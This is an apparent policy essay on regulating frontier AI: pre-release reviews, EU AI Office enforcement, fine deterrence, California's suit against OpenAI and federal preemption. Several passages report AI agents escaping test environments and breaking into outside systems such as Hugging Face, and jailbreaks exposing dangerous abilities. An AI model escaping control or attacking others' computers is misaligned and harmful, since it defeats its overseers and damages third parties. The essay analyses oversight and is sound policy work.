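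Even a 30-day review delays a model's benefits. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits over the ten months before a better one replaces it. The review then costs about $2 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the review has to reduce its probability by at least 0.2 percentage points to be worth it. If the model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the review would need to remove a fifth of that risk. If the chance is 0.1%, even a perfect review would cost more than it saved. A regulator could therefore keep the full month for models with new dangerous abilities and clear minor updates in a few days.

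Releasing a model in stages further reduces the drawbacks of requiring approval. Sexton would first give access to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, so that a hospital or power company could fix the weaknesses a new model finds before criminals can use the model. GPT-5.6 came out roughly this way, though officials had not published criteria for who counted as trusted.

In a thirty-day review, a team running 100 tests an hour could complete 72,000 tests. If the tests were independent and none found a fault, the failure rate would probably be below 1 in 24,000. But testers may find a serious fault on day 25, and once the developer changes a filter to fix it, the tests on the old version no longer fully apply. A regulator that could pause the review whenever this happened would have no real deadline, so a better rule might allow one extension of fixed length, with published reasons.

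### Competitors and foreign rivals

A compulsory review could help the largest developers. A start-up with nothing to sell that spends $100 million a month on chips and staff loses that much each month it waits, whereas an established company keeps earning from its previous model. A large company can also hire former officials who know how to prepare an application. Legislators can limit this advantage by paying for the tests from a levy on large developers and giving every applicant the same deadline. They cannot safely exempt small companies altogether, because a small developer's model may be just as dangerous.

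Foreign competition is harder to deal with than domestic competition. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. If every American company waits a month, their positions relative to one another hardly change, but they all lose a month to any foreign developer that doesn't wait. The best Chinese open models are still some months behind the American ones, so a review of a few weeks probably wouldn't erase the American lead, but repeated six-month reviews might.

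### Political misuse

The best-supported objection is that governments will use approval for political ends. The James Madison Institute predicted that a regulatory choke point, however well intended, would become "a tool of political power". Sexton, who supports mandatory review, suspects that politics played some part in the Fable case. The Defense Department had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in ability, received very different treatment. These facts don't prove retaliation, but because the government has published no reasons, nobody outside it can rule retaliation out.

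Supporters can reply that this happened without a licensing law. A statute could require officials to apply one standard to every company, publish their reasons and defend them in court. That would improve on the summer of 2026, but the statute would also make the power permanent and easier to defend legally, so a president who wanted to punish a company might need only a plausible safety concern.

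Some protections come from constitutional law. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it lacked procedural safeguards. The Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Such protections would have helped in June, when users and customers had no published explanation to challenge.

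IVOs could reduce the White House's influence over the decision to block a model. But under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, still issues the order and can ignore the evidence and advice an IVO provides.

### Approving a model with weak tests

Even a fair approval process would depend on tests that cannot show that a model is safe. The Washington Examiner opinion article cites this weakness in arguing for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which it says would attract money and talent to the science needed for better tests.

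The weakness of tests is a stronger argument against requiring a licence for each model than against letting officials block dangerous ones. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, officials have enough evidence to block it. A licensing authority must also decide whether to approve every model in which testers found nothing, and its approval may persuade customers that those models are safe. On present evidence, the more defensible law would give officials compulsory access, a short waiting period and the power to block a model for stated reasons. It would describe the remaining models as "not blocked" rather than "approved" or "safe".

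A weak review can go unnoticed for a long time, since most models will cause no catastrophe whether anyone examined them or not. A few signs would show up earlier:

- the regulator never blocks, delays or restricts any model;
- outside researchers find a serious jailbreak within days of a release;
- the released version has different filters or tools from the version the regulator tested;
- a company's "limited preview" grows to millions of users before the review ends.

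One jailbreak proves little, because experts eventually find a way around almost every safeguard. But Fable 5 had already gone through safety evaluations when another company found a jailbreak that alarmed different officials. Either the evaluators had missed something important, or the officials gave the jailbreak more weight than the evaluators would have. The government should have published which explanation was correct.

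### Models already at work inside the company

A review tied to release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an unreleased model carried out most of it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

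SAFE would do this, but its regulator would have to decide which internal models count. The company in the earlier audit example used 14 versions in one year. Reviewing them one after another, at 30 days each, would take 420 days. The regulator could run reviews in parallel or limit them to versions that are clearly more capable than anything it has already tested. It could also let the company use a new version under tight restrictions, such as no internet access and a small number of users, while evaluators inside the company examine it.

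Developers would probably resent a delay at this stage more than one before release, because they use each new model to help build the next. A month's delay to a model that does research could postpone its successors as well as some sales. People who think AI development is moving too fast to control would see that as a reason to support the rule.

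## Penalties, regulators and who oversees them

A developer that breaks a safety rule usually gains something, such as a few weeks' lead over a competitor or the money it saved by not building a safeguard. It will be tempted to break the rule again unless someone is likely to notice and can impose a penalty larger than the gain. The European Union has the widest powers to detect and penalize violations. The American states mostly have small fines, and the federal government has no penalties designed for frontier developers, though it can use other laws, as it did with export controls in June.

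### From complaint to court in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or finding | Act on reports from insiders, business customers or its scientific panel | Reporting tools open since August |
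| Informal dialogue | Ask questions that the company answers voluntarily | Continuous since 2025 |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | More than 30 companies |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Demand access to a model and test it | None announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require the company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
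| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |
| Court | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | No fine to review |

Suppose the developer in the earlier examples releases a model in Europe that takes over nine of 40 simulated networks. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards for such a model, but these will not be ready for another week. A former tester reports this through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool.

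Officials would probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". In these exchanges, officials ask how a company assesses and reduces its risks, and the company answers voluntarily. The dialogues began a year before the formal powers did, and the Commission expects to continue or expand them.

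If talking does not settle the matter, the Commission can send a formal request. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) covers the documents that the act obliges a company to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Officials could therefore ask for the logs of all 400 test attempts and the date on which each safeguard went live. If the company sent 60 logs and called them complete, it would risk a fine for that answer alone. Article 101 caps fines for bad answers and refused access at 3 per cent of turnover, the same as for other breaches, although Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower cap of 1 per cent.

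Officials can also test the model themselves. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), their access can include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did, which keeps the test questions secret. It can appoint outside experts after considering any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the past year, and the company may object to an expert who lacks independence or skill.

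If the tests confirm the danger, the Commission can order the company to fix it. The two may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments. This developer might offer to turn off the model's network tools for European users until the safeguards work, and the Commission could make that offer legally binding. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Recalling an open model would achieve much less than withdrawing one that runs on the company's own servers, which would take minutes.

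Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see almost the whole file, but may not share what they read with the company. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and must consider how serious it was and how long it lasted.

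Before any of this, the Commission can issue an interim order to keep the model off the market if the company appears at first sight to have broken the act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. This power is already law, and it is close to the power to stop a release that the American bills would create.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. If this developer's breach ended in March 2027 and officials first asked about it in March 2031, they could still fine the company until March 2036. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft with six steps that restart the period and the same ten-year limit. The limit excludes time a case spends in court.

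The many models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 are mostly exempt for now. Their providers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, and he had found the office very cooperative until then.

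More than 30 companies received requests. A Commission spokesman said some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Most of the requests went to companies that were not already talking to the office informally. Accounts differ on whether the largest laboratories were among the recipients. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission had not published the names.

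By October the AI Office had sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office wrote to them about the summer's hacking incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

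The Commission may have trouble going further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing. Huxiu argues that it may not, because the act excludes research models and a company becomes a "provider" only by putting a model on the market. On that reading, a company would have no duties under the act for an unreleased prototype, however dangerous it was. But both companies also sell models in Europe, and officials can reasonably ask whether the same weak test environments affect those models. A fine for what the prototype did would be much harder to defend in court than a fine for a misleading answer about it.

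Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of a recall at a press briefing on 11 September. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any company to change or withdraw a model.

The office has good reasons to start with conversation. It is small, the companies know their systems better than it does, and an engineer on a call may explain a weakness that a lawyer would remove from a written answer. Formal cases are also slow. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened its case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. X's fine came in December 2025, two years after the case began, and an AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

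Outsiders cannot tell a productive dialogue from an endless one. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". He wanted the office to use its powers more actively. A fixed time limit would meet much of this criticism. The office could give a company 30 days to resolve a concern informally, then send a formal request if it had not.

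### When a fine deters

State penalties are far smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

| Place | Largest fine on a large developer |
|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois | $3 million for repeat violations |
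| European Union | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | 30 million won, or about $20,000 |

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever the gain was larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. With *G* as the gain and *F* as the fine, the chance of paying that is just high enough to deter is:

*p* = *G*/*F*

Suppose releasing a model a week early, before its safeguards are ready, is worth $20 million to the company. A $1 million fine cannot deter this even if the company is certain to pay, because it still gains $19 million. California's law doesn't make clear whether each day of the early release would count as a separate violation, but even if it did, the fines would total $7 million and the company would still profit.

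| Fine | Chance of paying needed to cancel a $20 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (Illinois, repeat violation) | No chance is high enough |
| $30 million (EU maximum, turnover of $1 billion) | 67 per cent |
| $150 million (a tenth of the EU maximum, turnover of $50 billion) | 13 per cent |
| $1.5 billion (EU maximum, turnover of $50 billion) | 1.3 per cent |

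A company pays a fine only if somebody notices the breach, the regulator pursues it and the fine survives in court. Suppose the chances of these steps are 30, 50 and 60 per cent, each assuming the previous one has happened. The company then has a 9 per cent chance of paying, above the 1.3 per cent needed for the maximum fine to deter it. On average, the maximum fine would cost it $135 million, but a fine of a tenth of the maximum would cost $13.5 million, less than it would gain by releasing early.

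Delay weakens the fine further. If the company pays after three years and discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, a $1.5 billion fine is equivalent to paying about $1.1 billion today, and the chance of paying needed to deter the company rises to 1.8 per cent. The size of the gain matters more than the delay. If a month's lead were worth $500 million, even the maximum fine would deter the company only if it had a one in three chance of having to pay.

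Legislators could instead base the fine on the harm the company risked. If skipping a safeguard adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the company imposes an expected loss of $100 million on others. If it has a one in four chance of having to pay, the fine would have to be $400 million to make it take that loss into account. That amount is well within the European cap for a company with $50 billion in turnover, but 400 times California's cap.

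Supporters of smaller fines can argue that the fine is only part of what a violation costs a company. If a company worth $1 trillion loses 0.1 per cent of its value after a public finding against it, its owners lose $1 billion. But investors may ignore a violation that every competitor also commits. A stronger argument is that very large fines might lead companies to hide incidents or write vaguer promises. A fine that grew with turnover but fell sharply for companies that quickly reported their own breaches would address both problems.

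### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest American case so far avoids the $1 million limit by relying on older laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information at the end of September. Bonta sued on 16 November, a little over four months after the attack.

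The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case through the unfair competition law, which bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones and so lets the state pursue breaches of most other statutes. But the attorney general doesn't need SB 53 to win. SB 53's definition of an incident probably did not cover the attack, and its penalties would be trivial for OpenAI.

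Unfair competition penalties are even smaller per violation, at up to $2,500, but a court may count every misleading statement, or every person it reached, as a violation. At the maximum penalty, 8,000 violations would cancel the $20 million gain from an early release. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a similar one on false advertising against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

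Much of the case concerns the difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the public that it ran its tests under strict control, while it deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the further charge that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation.

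The nuisance claim is riskier. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. The state would have to persuade a judge that unsafe AI testing qualifies. Courts have disagreed about modern uses of nuisance law. Three former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts found them responsible for a nuisance in people's homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioids, saying that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's tests may fit nuisance law more easily than either case, since its agents broke into other people's computers. The claim about misleading statements still looks safer, because the state can compare OpenAI's published assurances with its internal records, if it can get them.

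OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesman who cites the technical and independent reports the company published, its stronger safeguards, and its continued engagement with the attorney general. The complaint about fairness has some merit, because models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems. However, it is no defence to a charge of misleading the public, and the state alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI.

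Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he challenges. Taking away profits alone is not enough to deter a company that may never face a case. If it has a one in four chance of losing a $20 million gain, it still keeps $15 million on average. Ordering changes could accomplish more. For example, a judge might require test environments with no route to the internet, appoint an outside monitor to check them, and penalize OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed.

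Other plaintiffs are suing under the same law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits, including Public Citizen, ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property. Campaign groups would once have failed this test, but in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging.

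### Staff, money and capture

A regulator also needs people who can tell when a company's answer is wrong. CAISI has a budget of about $15 million to test American models, examine foreign ones, and help write guidance and standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deep audit costs $1 million or more, so the entire budget would pay for at most 15. If CAISI spent nothing on salaries, its budget would cover the $400,000 computing bill from METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI 37 times.

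The AI Office has more legal power but a similar staffing problem. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser. Part-time advisers can choose the right tests, but the office still needs people to run them and read the logs.

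California divides the work between its attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the attorney general's office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". That is a sensible start, but the emergency office needs such people too, because if nobody there recognises a worrying report, the attorney general may never hear about it.

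Three older security regimes suggest what else these agencies will need. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has mock attackers try to break into each American nuclear plant at least once every three years, so it knows more about a plant's defences than the paperwork shows. The US health department's audits of medical privacy and security were shallower, and its inspector general found in 2024 that they had covered only 8 of 180 requirements. The federal programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists had inspectors and risk tiers for thousands of sites, but the inspectors could no longer enforce anything after Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. An AI regulator therefore needs permanent legal authority, and it should stage its own mock attacks on a developer's defences instead of only reading about them.

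Fees on developers, like those Illinois will charge, can protect an agency from budget cuts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs this way. But fees can also give companies influence over the agency. Drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and every few years they negotiate with it over the review deadlines the money will support. Only about five companies would pay an AI regulator, so each would matter more to it than any single drug company does to the FDA. The legislature should therefore set the budget and divide it among the companies by a fixed formula, with no negotiation over what the agency does in return.

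The companies can also hire the agency's staff. Most US civil servants on the standard pay scale earn less than $200,000 a year, and frontier laboratories pay experienced researchers several times that. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonizing the companies. Banning all moves to industry would be a mistake, since the agencies need people who have worked in laboratories, and few of them would join if they could never go back. A one-year waiting period, like the one for senior American bank examiners, is a reasonable compromise. Under the European rules, outside lawyers and experts who see a case file must tell the Commission if they join the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it. A similar rule could apply to officials.

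### Who checks the regulator

Companies can challenge a regulator that treats them too harshly. In Europe they can reply to the findings and go to court. In California the attorney general has to persuade a judge before a company pays anything. Developers can also challenge the law itself. xAI sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires summaries of training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and compels speech, in breach of the First. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing, but the same arguments could threaten SB 53's transparency reports. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over its AI law.

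The public has much less protection against a regulator that is too lenient. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, so if he declines to act, a citizen who thinks a developer broke its framework cannot sue under that law. The EU offers slightly more protection. A business customer whose complaint started a case may comment before the Commission closes it, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on misleading information or if the company breaks its commitments. A member of the public who suspects the regulator of favouring a company can do little except complain.

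Regular reports on the agencies' own work would help to fill this gap. The states' yearly incident summaries will describe the companies more than the agencies. In Europe, on 16 November, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A useful public report would give the number of complaints, formal requests and evaluations, how long companies took to answer, and the reasons for closing cases without action. It need not name a company or reveal a weakness. If the AI Office reported, for example, 40 dialogues with an average length of 14 months and no formal measures, legislators could ask why the dialogues took so long and why none led to formal measures.

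The US government's own testing framework falls well short of this. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that officials were still refusing to disclose it. There are good reasons to keep test questions and discovered weaknesses secret, but it is much harder to justify hiding basic facts such as who makes the decision and how a company can contest it. Without those facts, neither Congress nor the companies can tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

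### Federal law and state law

Some of these checks could disappear if federal law replaced the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the task force has to convince judges that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. One argument is that states are regulating business far beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's animal welfare rules for pork sold in the state, even though nearly all of it came from other states.

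Congress could displace the state laws much more easily by passing a federal law. The best reason to do so is that the federal government's intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have expertise that California's emergency office lacks, such as the ability to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work. A frontier model also poses the same dangers in every state, and voters in Ohio have no say over the rules that California effectively sets for them.

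The three state laws share most of their definitions, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires the auditor Illinois requires will meet most of the duties in all three. Developers also complain of a patchwork of conflicting laws, which is a weak objection for frontier models at present but would become stronger if ten more states each wrote their own tests.

The argument for keeping the state laws is that they already exist, whereas Congress has discussed frontier AI for years without passing a general law. California was able to investigate and sue within months of the attack. States can also act when a federal agency is short of staff or under political pressure. But elected state attorneys general have political ambitions too, and may choose to sue a famous defendant over a more dangerous one.

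The same three older industries show how Congress could divide authority between the federal government and the states. For nuclear power, only the federal government regulates radiation safety, and states may not add stricter rules. For medical privacy, federal law sets a minimum, states may go further, and since 2009 state attorneys general have been able to sue under the federal rules. The chemical programme left stricter state rules in place unless they actually conflicted with it, so when it lapsed in 2023, states with their own rules still had some protection.

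The health-care arrangement seems the best fit for frontier AI. A federal agency would set the technical standards, and the fifty state attorneys general could enforce them if the agency didn't. Nuclear regulation works with a single authority because that authority has decades of experience, an assured income and inspectors at every plant, none of which any federal AI agency has.

If the FRONTIER Act replaced the state laws, it would also change which companies have to comply. The retail group in the earlier example would count as small and lose most of its duties, while the laboratory with high spending and little revenue would gain some.

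Timing could cause a worse gap. If Congress cancelled the state laws in March 2027 and the new federal agency took 18 months to write its rules and hire staff, no American law would require a safety framework until September 2028. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.
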